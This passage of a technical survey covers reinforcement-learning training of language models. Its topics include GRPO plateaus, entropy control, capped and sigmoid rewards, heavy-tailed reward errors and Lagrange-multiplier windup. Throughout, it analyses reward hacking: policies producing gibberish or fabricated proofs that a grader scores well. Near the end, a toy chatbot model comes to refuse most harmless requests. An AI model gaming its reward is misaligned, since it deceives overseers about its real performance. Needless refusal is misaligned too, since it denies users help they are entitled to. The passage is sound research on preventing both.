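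If a grader checks only the final answer and all 16 answers are correct, both spreads in Liang and colleagues' formula are zero and the means are equal, so every advantage is zero. This contradicts their claim that the contrast between different solution paths restores the signal even when every answer is correct. With such a grader, CUTS helps only if some of its answers fail on easy problems or succeed on hard ones.

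The 4-billion-parameter model scored 41.7% on AIME25 with CUTS and 26.6% with plain GRPO. The paper's headline gain of "15.1%" is this difference in percentage points. The 1.7-billion-parameter model gained 5.3 points. The larger model's answers grew to more than 1,800 tokens, and its entropy rose steadily. Liang and colleagues chose CUTS over an entropy bonus because a bonus penalizes confidence everywhere and can make the reasoning incoherent.

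In the same paper, plain GRPO on a harder set of problems, DAPO-17K, reached 54.1% on AIME25, and CUTS raised this by only 1.9 points. Changing the problems helped more than changing how the model sampled its answers. This supports the view that the lack of spread in scores was the main obstacle on MATH, although the two data sets differ in more than difficulty. Before this training, the 4-billion-parameter model already scored 42.1% in its "thinking" mode, which produces longer reasoning, so CUTS may have brought out an existing ability.

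"Collapse" may also be too strong a word for what happened under plain GRPO, which looks more like a stall. Entropy stagnated but didn't fall to zero. The share of AIME25 problems that the model solved at least once in 16 attempts rose from 48.0% to 57.9%, which would be surprising if its outputs had lost most of their variety. Tied scores stop the reward from changing the policy, but they don't by themselves make its outputs less varied.

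Other work also finds that ordinary training gains little from solved problems. In *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026), such training changed the average score across five mathematics benchmarks by 0.1 points. Problems that a model solves about half the time give the strongest signal, which fits GRPO's formula, where the average size of the advantages peaks at a 50% success rate. *Learning from Saturated Data* (2026) discusses an apparent exception, in which training on a single problem kept raising scores after the model had mastered it. Most of that gain came from better answer formatting, not better reasoning.

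### How a policy can stop exploring before the scores tie

Li and colleagues describe a plateau that can appear while many answers are still wrong. They prove that, for small updates, raising the probability of an output that is already likely under the policy lowers the policy's entropy, and lowering that probability raises it. For a choice between two tokens with probabilities of 80% and 20%, the entropy is 0.50. It falls to 0.33 if the first token's probability rises to 90%, and rises to 0.61 if that probability drops to 70%.

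Li and colleagues found that policies give higher probabilities to answers with positive advantages than to those with negative ones. The narrowing effect is therefore stronger than the opposing one, even though GRPO's advantages sum to zero within each group. The favored solutions then appear more often in later batches, where training reinforces them again.

They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on up to 400,000 mathematics problems and compared plain GRPO with Entrocraft, their method for controlling entropy. The table shows accuracy in percent.

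| Training samples | GRPO, MATH-500 | Entrocraft, MATH-500 | GRPO, AIME25 | Entrocraft, AIME25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 75.2 | 76.9 | 9.9 | 13.1 |
| 200,000 | 75.4 | 78.9 | 10.1 | 14.2 |
| 300,000 | 75.6 | 79.3 | 9.6 | 14.8 |
| 400,000 | 76.6 | 79.9 | 9.4 | 16.2 |

GRPO's accuracy barely improved after the first 100,000 samples, though it was still far below the maximum. So the grader's ceiling can't explain the plateau, and a grader with a longer scale would probably not have removed it.

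Entrocraft steers entropy toward a target range by discarding some answers. When entropy falls below the range, it discards answers with positive advantages, so the remaining updates raise entropy. When entropy is above the range, it discards answers with negative advantages. The best schedule lowered the target range steadily during training, from 0.6–0.7 to 0.1–0.2.

A fixed target of 0.5 became unstable after about 200,000 samples. Li and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of wrong answers late in training, which left the updates that raise entropy dependent on very few samples. If they are right, rising scores can weaken the controller meant to preserve exploration, and a batch in which every group is tied would disable it.

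Higher entropy doesn't guarantee better performance, however. Li and colleagues say that changes in entropy are not directly tied to accuracy, and the random-reward runs improved whether entropy rose or fell. The comparison with GRPO supports their particular method and schedule more than a general rule that exploration prevents plateaus.

### A formula for the training curve

Ghosh and colleagues model how the average reward approaches its plateau. They reduce the whole policy to one number, its average reward, and treat the gap e between that number and its resting value like the position of a weight on a damped spring:

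M · d²e/dt² + C · de/dt + K · e = random force

The optimizer's momentum adds to the inertia M. Using answers from an older copy of the policy also adds to M and reduces the damping C. The stiffness K determines how strongly the reward is pulled back to its resting value. Larger groups reduce the random force without changing the average path.

When damping dominates, the average reward R follows a saturation law:

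R(t) = R∞ − (R∞ − R₀) · e^(−λt), with λ = K/C

R₀ is the starting reward, R∞ is the plateau, and λ is the rate of approach. If the reward starts at 0.4, the plateau is 0.9 and λ is 0.01 per step, the reward reaches about 0.72 after 100 steps and 0.88 after 300. A version of the formula that keeps the inertia also reproduces the slow start of real runs. It explained at least 91% of the variance in the training curves of three models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, on grade-school word problems.

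This good fit doesn't show why a curve flattens. R∞ is a fitted value and can lie well below the grader's maximum. Ghosh and colleagues therefore also track the share of prompts whose answers all receive the same score. That share grew during training, most clearly in DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat, so a curve could have flattened either because the policy had reached its resting point or because many groups of answers no longer produced a signal.

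They use the same law to look for reward hacking. If training improves real ability, the reward on held-out problems, which the optimizer never uses, should level off along with the training reward. If the training reward approaches its plateau while the held-out reward lags behind, the policy may have learned something that works only on the training problems. Rearranging the law gives a straight line with slope λ:

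−log(R∞ − R(t)) = λt − log(R∞ − R₀)

Ghosh and colleagues estimate this slope for both rewards over a moving window and divide the held-out slope by the training slope. A ratio near 1 means the two rewards are leveling off together. They treat a ratio near 0 as a sign of reward hacking.

Late in training, the ratio becomes undefined. In the ideal equation λ is constant, but once the measured training reward has flattened, its remaining variation is mostly noise. The estimated slope approaches zero, and dividing by it produces large spikes. The logarithm can also fail near the plateau. Suppose the plateau is 0.9 and measurements vary by up to 0.01 in either direction. When the true reward is 0.85, the measured gap lies between 0.04 and 0.06, and its logarithm is usable. At 0.895, the measured gap can be negative and so have no real logarithm. The test therefore fails once the training reward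 has saturated, when a developer might most want to know whether the policy is still changing in harmful ways.

The ratio is hard to interpret even earlier in training. With groups of four, Nemotron-Mini-4B and DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat showed the lag proposed as a sign of hacking, but ordinary overfitting or slower learning on new problems could also produce it. Ghosh and colleagues measured held-out performance only every 100 steps, and the law fitted most of the held-out curves poorly with groups of four.

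A more basic limitation is that the same kind of grader scores both sets of problems. If the grader overrates a certain kind of answer on both sets, a policy that learns to produce such answers will score well on both, so the two rewards will level off together and the ratio will stay near 1. Detecting this kind of reward hacking requires a second measure that doesn't share the grader's mistakes.

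## Capped rewards as a defense against reward hacking, and their limits

A saturated grader can hide errors and halt learning, yet developers often saturate rewards on purpose. In early work on Atari games, researchers clipped each change in the game's score to the range from −1 to 1. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) found that as training raised a learned reward model's score, a separate measure of quality first rose and then fell. A cap makes all scores above some level equally valuable, which removes the incentive to raise them further.

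### A sigmoid that prevented a collapse

In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025, since revised), Fu, Zhao and colleagues compared several ways of reshaping a reward. They fine-tuned Gemma2-2B, a small language model, on good responses, then trained it with PPO against a reward model that picked the better response in about 70% of test pairs. Each run made one pass through about 33,000 examples, and they evaluated ten checkpoints along the way.

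Their own method applies a sigmoid to a centered score:

reward = average over m of σ(r − r_m)

Here r is the raw score of the policy's response, and r_m is the raw score of a response that the fine-tuned model gave to the same prompt before reward training. By the Bradley–Terry formula, each term is the predicted probability that the policy's response beats the earlier one. The reward starts near 0.5, where the sigmoid is steepest, and can't exceed 1.

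The table shows results after one pass. DeepSeek-V3, a language model, compared each policy's responses with the fine-tuned model's on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of instructions. The win rate includes a correction for response length, and 50% means no change from the fine-tuned model. MT-Bench scores for conversations range from 0 to 10.

| Reward used in training | Length-controlled win rate | Average length | MT-Bench |
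|---|---|---|---|
| None (the fine-tuned model) | 50% | 899 | 4.6 |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 2,008 | 1.9 |
| Raw score, standardized by a running mean and spread | 0.03% | 3,183 | 1.5 |
| Raw score, clipped to one standard deviation around a running mean | 0% | 3,096 | 1.3 |
| Log-sigmoid of a centered score | 47.56% | 1,556 | 4.8 |
| Min-max: raw score rescaled by the lowest and highest seen so far | 66.98% | 1,159 | 4.9 |
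| Sigmoid of the centered score | 70.81% | 1,207 | 5.1 |

When the raw score was the reward, it kept rising while the responses became useless. One policy was asked for presentation slides about chip design in aerospace and produced a meaningless string of technical and astronomical words. Another was asked to compare the prices of trips to the Caribbean and Las Vegas, but it praised the Caribbean at length and gave no prices.

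Fu and colleagues also tried changing the reward model itself. Averaging the weights of five reward models gave a win rate of 60.67%, but two other changes gave 0%. In a second pass through the data, the win rate held steady with the sigmoid but fell with min-max and with the averaged reward model.

They give two reasons for capping the reward. The first is that large rewards make it hard to train the critic, the network that predicts scores for PPO. They prove that with rewards between −1 and 1, the variance of the total the critic must predict is at most 1/(1 − γ)², where γ discounts later rewards. With their γ of 0.999, this limit is a million, so the theorem explains little. A simpler and stronger argument is that the sigmoid reward arrives once, at the end of a response, and lies between 0 and 1, so its variance can't exceed 0.25. The critic's measured errors were indeed smaller and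 steadier with the sigmoid.

The second reason is that the reward model was less reliable at high scores. Its predicted preferences tracked DeepSeek-V3's judgments up to about 0.8 but were a poor guide to quality above that.

### Why some caps failed

Clipping rewards to a running band gave a win rate of 0%. The band limits every reward, but its upper limit moves with the policy's average score. With a standard deviation of 1, the limit is 1 when the running mean is 0 and 2 once the mean reaches 1, so the policy can keep earning more reward by scoring higher. The band restricts how far a response's reward can exceed recent ones, but not how high rewards can eventually go. In a separate test, a fixed ceiling of 5 on the raw score reduced hacking.

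Min-max also has moving limits, yet it was the second-best method, possibly because it acted mainly as a stronger KL penalty. If raw scores have ranged over 20 points, min-max shrinks each raw point to 0.05 but leaves the KL penalty unchanged, so the penalty counts 20 times as much relative to the score. With clipping, a raw point inside the band still counts as 1. Fu and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but they found that raising the KL penalty's coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the raw score and improved the win rate.

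A fixed cap can also fail if it comes too late. Fu and colleagues tried a sigmoid that rises abruptly around a score of 3:

σ(3(x − 3))

The late sigmoid's slope at x = 0 is about 0.0004, compared with 0.25 for the ordinary sigmoid, so the policy learned slowly at first. It hacked the reward later in training. If x is the centered score, a predicted preference of 0.8 corresponds to x ≈ 1.4. The late sigmoid is only 0.008 there, so nearly all of its reward lies at higher scores, where the reward model is unreliable.

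Centering matters for a similar reason. A reward model's raw scores have no natural zero, so a sigmoid of the raw score may start on a flat part of the curve. In the experiments, the uncentered sigmoid did substantially worse than the centered one, even when the centered one used only one earlier response for comparison.

### Other models and training methods

Fu and colleagues compared the sigmoid with the raw score on a second set of conversations, using four base models. With PPO, the raw score led to hacking in Gemma2-2B and to complete collapse in Gemma2-9B and Llama3.1-8B. The sigmoid avoided these failures. Qwen3-4B-Base improved steadily with either reward.

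The benefit was smaller with GRPO, which has no critic. On Llama3.1-8B, the win rate with the raw score fell from about 0.68 to 0.52 late in training, while the run with the sigmoid ended near 0.62. On Qwen3-4B-Base, the raw score finished slightly ahead, with a win rate of 0.84 compared with 0.81 for the sigmoid. Fu and colleagues take the difference between PPO and GRPO as evidence that a stable critic is an important part of the sigmoid's benefit.

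A simpler method, direct preference optimization (DPO), often did as well or better. DPO trains the policy on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model, and it reached about 0.74 on Llama3.1-8B. It has no score to cap, but *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that researchers have found the same rise and fall in quality with methods of this kind.

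The win rates in this second set of experiments came from another language model, GPT-5-nano. As a check, two of the researchers judged 200 responses from one PPO run that used the sigmoid. One preferred the policy's response in 70.0% of cases and the other in 71.5%, close to GPT-5-nano's 68.5%. Each agreed with GPT-5-nano on about three quarters of the individual cases.

Fu and colleagues found that the sigmoid did little to improve the best checkpoint of a run. Its main advantage was that the reward and the win rate both stayed high for longer. They therefore suggest stopping when the training reward levels off, since the win rate was still high at that point. A developer could then choose a checkpoint without repeatedly running outside benchmarks.

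This signal can be misleading. Wahi (2026) warns in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that quality may start to fall before the score stops rising. A sigmoid also flattens the reward curve by construction, so a developer needs to plot the raw score too. In the Llama run with GRPO and the sigmoid, the raw score kept rising while the win rate fell.

### Why a cap can work

The KL penalty suggests another reason for a cap to help, and it doesn't depend on a critic. With s for an output's score and β for the price of the penalty, the earlier formula for the best policy gives the odds between any two outputs a and b:

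π(a)/π(b) = [ref(a)/ref(b)] · e^((s_a − s_b)/β)

A tie makes the exponential 1, which leaves the reference odds unchanged.

Suppose good answers have a total probability of 10% under the reference model, and an exploit that fools the grader has a probability of 0.01%. If a cap gives them all the same score, the exploit makes up about 0.1% of the answers at the cap, however low β is. Now suppose there is no cap, the exploit scores 2 points higher than the good answers, and β is 0.2. Its odds relative to the good answers are then multiplied by e^10, or about 22,000, and it makes up about 96% of the two groups combined.

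More generally, if a fraction p of the reference model's outputs reach the cap, training to the optimum can multiply the probability of any of them by at most 1/p. In the example, p is about 10%, so the exploit can become at most ten times as common. The protection is weaker on hard tasks, where fewer outputs reach the cap. If only one in 10,000 does, an exploit that reaches the cap could become up to 10,000 times as common.

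With a capped reward, the optimizer can't distinguish good outputs from excellent ones. Suppose the grader is perfect, quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1 under the reference model, and a developer caps the score at 0.9. As β falls toward zero, the policy approaches an even spread of outputs between 0.9 and 1. Average quality stops at 0.95, and the KL divergence stops at ln 10, or about 2.3 nats. Without the cap, the policy reaches an average of 0.95 at about 2.0 nats and 0.99 at about 3.6. When the grader is accurate, the cap therefore limits average quality and makes the policy move further from the reference model to reach the same average.

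A smooth cap doesn't create exact ties, so its protection depends on β. Suppose the reward is a sigmoid of a centered score, which is 5 for the exploit and 3 for the good answers. The rewards are then 0.993 and 0.953. The exploit's share of the two groups is still only about 0.12% with β = 0.2, but it rises to about 78% with β = 0.005, the value Fu and colleagues used. With this smaller β, the exact optimum could still favor an exploit, so their sigmoid probably also worked for other reasons, such as a steadier critic or a training run that ended well before the optimum.

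### If the exploit is already common

The first example relied on the exploit being rare in the reference model. A tie protects much less when the exploit is common, as in the earlier case where flawed answers rose from 5% to about a third of all outputs.

Wahi gives an example with five possible outputs and two flawed graders. Grader A overrates the two rarest outputs, while grader B overrates the most common one.

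| Output | Reference probability | True quality | Score from A | Score from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The reference model's average quality is 0.31. Wahi finds that optimizing against grader A raises it to a peak of 0.67, but stronger optimization, at a lower β of 0.05, reduces it to about 0.40. Wahi doesn't test a cap, but its effect can be calculated with the same formula. Capping A's scores at 0.80 ties the best output, c, with the overrated ones, and average quality rises to 0.79. With a cap of 0.92, c still scores below the overrated outputs and average quality is only 0.51, so the developer needs to know roughly what score a good output should get.

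With grader B, strong optimization lowers average quality to 0.09. Capping the reward at 0.85 gives outputs a and c the same score, but a is about three times as common in the reference model. With the cap, average quality rises to 0.22, which is still lower than before training.

### If training doesn't reach the exact optimum

The formula suggests that plateaus are fairly safe, because tied scores give the policy no reason to favor the exploit. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) disagree in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*. They argue that graders reduce complex human goals to simple scores, so very different outputs, such as a valid proof and a fabricated argument, can receive the same score. Training then moves the policy toward the outputs that earn that score most easily.

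At the exact optimum, how easy an output is to produce matters only through its reference probability. But the formula compares finished outputs, while a policy often has to commit to an approach before it knows the result. Suppose honest attempts at a proof succeed half the time and earn a reward of 1 when they do, while fabricated arguments always earn 1. A valid proof and a fabrication get the same reward, but honest attempts average 0.5 and fabrications average 1. If the policy can't tell in advance which honest attempts will succeed, the formula applies to these averages instead. If the reference policy fabricates once for every 1,000 honest attempts, the optimal policy fabricates in about 1% of attempts at β = 0.2 and 96% at β = 0.05.

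This example supports Wang and colleagues' claim about low-effort outputs for hard tasks, but the gap between the approaches disappears as honest attempts become reliable. So a plateau is probably most exploitable while the policy still often fails to reach it honestly.

Gradient training can also change the relative odds of outputs with exactly the same score. In the simplest model, the policy stores one adjustable number for each output, and each update changes that number in proportion to the output's probability times its advantage. Among tied outputs with a positive advantage, the more common ones therefore gain probability relative to the rarer ones. This could favor an exploit that uses one fixed phrase. Suppose good answers have a total probability of 10%, spread evenly over a million wordings, and the exploit has a probability of 0.01%. Each good wording then has a probability of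 0.00001%, so the exploit is a thousand times as common as any of them. Real networks share parameters among similar outputs, so the good wordings would also reinforce one another, which makes the net effect hard to predict.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* argues that hacking often occurs at sharp peaks of the score, where a small change in the output changes the score a lot. In one run on grade-school mathematics, the gradient grew sharply just as the policy began to exploit its judge and true performance collapsed. Penalizing large gradients prevented this. The paper acknowledges that it doesn't show the penalty avoids regions where the score is flat but wrong. A plateau full of exploits is such a region, so the penalty may not help there.

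### If there is no KL penalty

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that without a KL penalty, the objective includes only the expected reward. Every policy that always reaches the cap is then optimal, regardless of the reference model, including one that produces only the exploit. Even a very small penalty would select the policy that keeps the reference odds.

Some recent training recipes for tasks with rule-based rewards drop the penalty because it slows learning and may not improve results. The reference model still matters, because training starts from it and usually stops before the policy has moved very far. But the formula no longer guarantees that a rare exploit will stay rare.

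Dropping the penalty makes an uncapped reward riskier too. At the optimum, all the probability goes to an exploit if it scores even slightly higher than every other output. A cap removes that advantage, but the details of training then determine which of the tied outputs are favored.

### Rare outputs with enormous scores

In some cases, a KL penalty can't prevent hacking without a cap. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies graders whose errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are rare but much more common than under an exponential distribution. Formally, X is heavy-tailed if, for every t > 0, e^(tx) · P(X > x) grows without limit as x increases.

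If the reference model's scores are heavy-tailed, there is provably a policy with an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference model. Such a policy behaves almost exactly like the reference model but occasionally produces an output with an enormous score.

For example, suppose the probability of a score above x is 1/x³ for x of at least 1. A policy could raise the probability of a score above one million from 10⁻¹⁸ to 10⁻⁴. Its average score would rise by about 150, with a KL divergence of only about 0.003 nats. The other 99.99% of its outputs would be no better than before.

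A cap on individual scores prevents this. If all scores lie within a range of width M, the average can't change by more than

M · √(KL/2)

Wahi uses this inequality to limit grading errors. With M = 1 and a KL divergence of 0.003, the average score can rise by at most about 0.04.

The cap must apply to each output. Kwa and colleagues show that applying a sigmoid to the policy's average score doesn't help, because a few extreme outputs can still push the average to its useful maximum while the rest of the policy stays unchanged. Capping each output has a drawback when the true stakes are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent whose developer clips its rewards, which leaves it no incentive to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one.

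The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested didn't appear to have this problem. Starling 7B-alpha's scores for ordinary text looked roughly normally distributed. Kwa and colleagues also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores, but the best one was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would require about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by only about 0.02. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible sequences, so it doesn't rule out worse cases.

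Kwa and colleagues also prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises average quality without limit, so a cap would only do harm. Gao and colleagues did see quality fall, so Kwa and colleagues suggest that real errors depend on quality, and that outputs with large positive errors tend to be bad. This fits the finding by Fu and colleagues that their reward model became unreliable at high scores.

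Developers can also change the penalty instead of the score. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) replaces KL with a Rényi divergence, which penalizes large increases in the probability of rare outputs more heavily. For a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, limiting this divergence also limits the average score.

### Ties throughout the scale

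Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) create ties at every level of the scale in *Discretizing Reward Models*. They argue that reward models give different scores to equally good answers and that policies learn to exploit those differences. For a question asking for a winner at Wimbledon in 2019, one reward model gave −1.3 to the answer Novak Djokovic and −19.3 to Robert Farah, although both had won titles. It gave −18.8 to Jack Sock, who hadn't won one, which was higher than Farah's score.

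The method scores each answer several times while randomly switching off small parts of the reward model, to estimate the uncertainty in each score. It then groups answers whose scores are probably close together and rewards each answer by its group's rank.

To test the method, they trained reward models on a mixture of two preferences, one for following instructions correctly and one for hedging words such as "possibly" and "maybe". When 20% of the training comparisons concerned hedging, a policy trained on the raw scores learned to hedge excessively and became worse at the task. Grouping the scores reduced the hedging and preserved performance. Clipping the most extreme 20% of scores worked well when hedging made up 10% of the comparisons, but failed badly when it made up 20%.

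They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO against four public reward models and tested it on mathematics and instruction following. Grouping improved the result by more than one standard deviation in 10 of 24 comparisons, and none of the other 14 showed a significant loss. In some cases, the improvement was only a reduction in the harm done by training. With one reward model and a weak KL penalty, training on raw scores lowered accuracy on the MATH problems from 47.2% to 39.5%, while training on grouped scores lowered it to 45.9%.

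The method removes small, meaningless differences but sets no fixed ceiling, so an exploit that scores clearly higher than every good answer forms its own group and still gets the highest reward. The method therefore best suits graders whose errors are smaller than the real differences in quality, as the paper's theory also assumes. The experiments covered only one base model and one training algorithm.

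### Setting the cap from real examples

Weng, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Aligned Reward Modeling with Target-Aware Bounded Optimization for Visual Generation*, choose the cap from data. They train image and video generators to show an attribute such as an anime style, and convert the raw score R into

B = −η · ln(1 + e^((T − R)/η))

The target T is the 75th percentile of the scores of real examples with the attribute, and η is half the spread between the 25th and 75th percentiles. Well below T, one more point of raw score adds about one point of reward. At T, it adds half a point. Far above T, it adds almost nothing, and B never exceeds zero.

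They tested this reward with a method that passes the score's gradient directly back through a video generator. The table compares this reward with the raw score. The anime measure comes from a separate evaluator, and the other two measure general video quality.

| Reward | Anime style | VBench average | VideoScore2 average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original generator) | 59.3 | 0.617 | 3.88 |
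| Raw score | 69.5 | 0.577 | 3.91 |
| Capped score | 68.7 | 0.589 | 4.00 |

The cap slightly weakened the anime style but preserved more general quality, although the VBench average still fell below the original generator's. The formula for B equals η · ln σ((R − T)/η), which is the log-sigmoid from Fu and colleagues' table with a different target and scale. Fu and colleagues' version had a win rate of only 47.56%, so the shape of the curve alone doesn't explain the better result here.

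Weng and colleagues also point out that GRPO can cancel a smooth cap, because dividing by the spread of the group's rewards undoes the compression. For a group averaging 2η above the target, the cap should shrink the update to about an eighth of its full size, but GRPO scales the update back up. This could be another reason the sigmoid helped less under GRPO in Fu and colleagues' experiments.

To preserve the effect of the cap, Weng and colleagues instead divide by a constant measured at the start of each training stage. On a smaller video generator, their version of GRPO scored 71.7 on the anime measure, compared with 67.2 for ordinary GRPO. The VBench average rose from 0.589 to 0.629, but only because the videos contained more motion; subject consistency and aesthetic quality both fell slightly. Their version also raises the target in stages and rebalances the steps of video generation,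 so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the constant divisor.

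## Internal variables that keep growing while the signal is stuck

Capping the reward can stop the optimizer, but a stored penalty can grow when the measured cost is capped. This growth, called windup, requires an accumulator and a persistent error. Lagrange multipliers, adjustable KL coefficients, the network's weights, and the optimizer's running averages are all accumulators, but only some of them wind up.

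### Multipliers as integral controllers

Constrained reinforcement learning trains a policy to maximize reward while keeping its average cost at or below a limit. The usual method subtracts λ · cost from the reward and adjusts the multiplier λ by integral control. In 2020, Stooke and colleagues explained a known problem with this method, which is that the cost can oscillate around the limit. They tested it in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots earn reward for reaching goals and incur a cost for touching hazards. In one task with a 12-jointed robot, the cost and the multiplier oscillated throughout training, a quarter of a cycle apart. The multiplier rises until the cost comes back down to the limit. By then the penalty is too strong, and it pushes the cost well below the limit. The multiplier falls in response, and the cost eventually rises past the limit again.

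A one-variable problem shows the effect. Suppose x should minimize 0.1x² subject to x = 1, and both x and λ start at zero:

dx/dt = −0.2x − λ

dλ/dt = x − 1

The variable x overshoots to about 1.73 before it settles at 1. Stooke and colleagues add a proportional term to the multiplier, which here means adding dx/dt to the second equation. With a gain of 1, the peak falls to about 1.09.

In Safety Gym, raising the integral gain alone reduced violations, but at the highest gains the penalty swung between extremes and the robots received less reward. Adding a proportional term removed most of the oscillation and kept rewards high over a wide range of integral gains. A derivative term, which acted only when the cost was rising, prevented overshoot and slowed the approach to the limit.

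In the one-variable problem, x overshoots even though nothing has a limit, so none of this is windup. An oscillating multiplier therefore isn't evidence of saturation by itself.

### Windup while a constraint is satisfied

Centorrino, Hoteit and colleagues (2026), in *SPPID*, explicitly link multipliers to windup. They write a constraint as g ≤ 0, where g could be the cost minus its limit, and consider a multiplier that only integrates g. While the policy satisfies the constraint by a margin, g is negative and the multiplier falls without bound, although its correct value is zero.

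Letting the multiplier go negative can make a later violation worse. Suppose the cost stays 0.05 below its limit for 10,000 steps and the integral gain is 0.01, so the multiplier falls from 0 to −5. If the cost then rises to 0.05 above the limit, the multiplier takes another 10,000 steps to return to zero, and until then it rewards the policy for incurring cost.

The usual rule avoids this by clamping the multiplier at zero. Centorrino and colleagues use a smoother correction:

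μ = ReLU(ξ + k_p · g)

dξ/dt = k_i(μ − ξ)

μ is the multiplier applied to the policy, ξ is the stored value, and k_p and k_i are gains. ReLU(z) is z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. While μ is positive, the second equation reduces to dξ/dt = k_i · k_p · g, which is ordinary integration. When μ is zero, it becomes dξ/dt = −k_i · ξ, so the stored value decays toward zero instead of drifting below it.

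With v for the command before the cutoff, ξ + k_p · g, the second equation becomes

dξ/dt = k_i · k_p · g + k_i(μ − v)

This law is back-calculation with the tracking time and integral time both set to 1/k_i, following the old rule of thumb that the two should be equal. Centorrino and colleagues derive it for optimization and don't present it as back-calculation.

They prove that ξ never becomes negative if it starts at zero or above, and that the system can rest only at points that meet the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, the standard first-order conditions for a constrained optimum. With inequality constraints, their proof that the system reaches such a point covers only convex problems, where every local minimum is also a global one. The proof also assumes that some point strictly satisfies every inequality constraint.

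Language-model training isn't convex, so the guarantee doesn't apply. Adding a derivative term for inequality constraints is also an open problem in this framework, because the term interacts with the cutoff at zero. Stooke and colleagues had used one successfully in simulation, but without a proof.

### A cost stuck at its maximum

The ReLU and the usual rule both keep the multiplier from drifting below zero while the constraint is satisfied, but neither sets an upper limit, so the multiplier can keep climbing while a reading is stuck at its maximum.

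For example, suppose a cost meter can't read above 1, the cost limit is 0.1 and the step size is 0.01. After 1,000 steps with the meter at its maximum, the multiplier reaches 9. If the cost then falls to 0.05, the multiplier takes 18,000 steps to return to zero.

The multiplier falls more slowly than it rises because the limit lies near the bottom of the scale. The largest possible error is 0.9 upward but only 0.1 downward, so even with a cost of zero, the multiplier would take 9,000 steps to unwind. With a limit of 0.01, the multiplier can rise 99 times as fast as it can fall. With a limit of exactly zero and a cost that can't be negative, it can never fall. Strict safety limits are therefore most prone to this kind of windup.

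The policy's behavior while the meter is stuck depends on why it is stuck. If the meter reads 1 for every output, no policy can satisfy the limit, which violates the assumption behind the convergence proof by Centorrino and colleagues. If some outputs read less than 1, the growing penalty pushes the policy toward them, and that growth may be necessary for the policy to leave the limit.

Many systems also rescale the objective. Stooke and colleagues divide it by 1 + λ so that a large multiplier doesn't cause huge updates:

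(reward − λ · cost) / (1 + λ)

The reward's weight is then 1/(1 + λ) and the cost's weight is λ/(1 + λ). At λ = 9, the weights are 0.1 and 0.9. If the cost is the same for every output, the policy learns nothing from it and, with plain gradient steps, learns from the reward at a tenth of the normal speed.

The rescaling also creates a limit like an actuator's. Raising λ from 9 to 99 increases the cost's weight only from 0.9 to 0.99, but λ is then eleven times as large and takes eleven times as long to unwind. Stooke and colleagues suggest controlling the bounded weight directly but leave testing this to future work.

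### Over-caution after the reading recovers

A simple model of a chatbot shows what a wound-up multiplier could do once the meter works again. Suppose each request has a risk p that answering it will cause harm, and these risks are spread evenly from 0 to 1. An answer earns a reward of 1 and incurs a cost of 1 with probability p. A refusal earns and costs nothing. A policy that maximizes reward − λ · cost answers only if p is below 1/λ. When λ is at least 1, its average cost is

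1/(2λ²)

To meet a limit of 0.1, the multiplier should be about 2.24, and the policy should answer about 45% of requests. If a faulty monitor reads 1 for everything, including refusals, for the first 1,000 steps of training, the multiplier reaches 9. When developers then repair the monitor, the policy is answering only the 11% of requests with the lowest risk, and the monitor's average reading is 0.006, far below the limit.

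Even if the policy adapts immediately to each new multiplier, it answers only a quarter of requests about 5,800 steps after the repair, and 40% after about 9,200 steps. The constraint is satisfied throughout, so a developer who looks only for violations would see no fault.

Real chatbots do refuse harmless requests, but that has many possible causes, and none of the work on multipliers discussed here attributes it to windup. The published evidence concerns related problems. *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) notes that the integral term usually grows rapidly when the limit is tight and the starting policy is unsafe. *LOCU* (Lim and Yoo, 2026) attributes unstable constraint satisfaction partly to aggressively growing multipliers in tests where a simulated ball had to follow a circular path. Neither observation requires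 a saturated meter, since a large, accurately measured error also makes an integral grow.

### Ways to limit the multiplier

Zhang and colleagues replace the running sum with a weighted average. With δ for the cost minus the limit, the stored value I becomes

I′ = I + w(δ − I)

where w is a constant between 0 and 1. If δ is stuck at 0.9, I approaches 0.9 and stops. This formula in their text also lets I fall, but their printed pseudocode applies a positive-part operation to the difference δ − I, which would allow the stored value only to rise.

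The following table applies several rules to the example in which the meter reads 1 for 1,000 steps and then 0.05.

| Rule | Multiplier while the meter is still at 1, after 1,000 steps | Further steps until it reaches zero |
|---|---|---|
| Usual rule, with a floor at zero | 9 | 18,000 |
| Usual rule with a ceiling of 3 | 3 | 6,000 |
| SPPID's rule, with k_p = 1 and k_i = 0.01 | 9.9 | about 17,900 |
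| Weighted average with w = 0.01, multiplied by 10 | 9 | about 290 |

SPPID's rule barely helps because its correction starts only when μ reaches zero. The weighted average recovers quickly but loses the main benefit of integral action, which is keeping the multiplier positive without a lasting violation. When the system settles, the average I equals the violation δ, so the multiplier stays positive only if the violation continues. If the policy needs a multiplier of 2 and the average is multiplied by 10, the cost must stay 0.2 above its limit.

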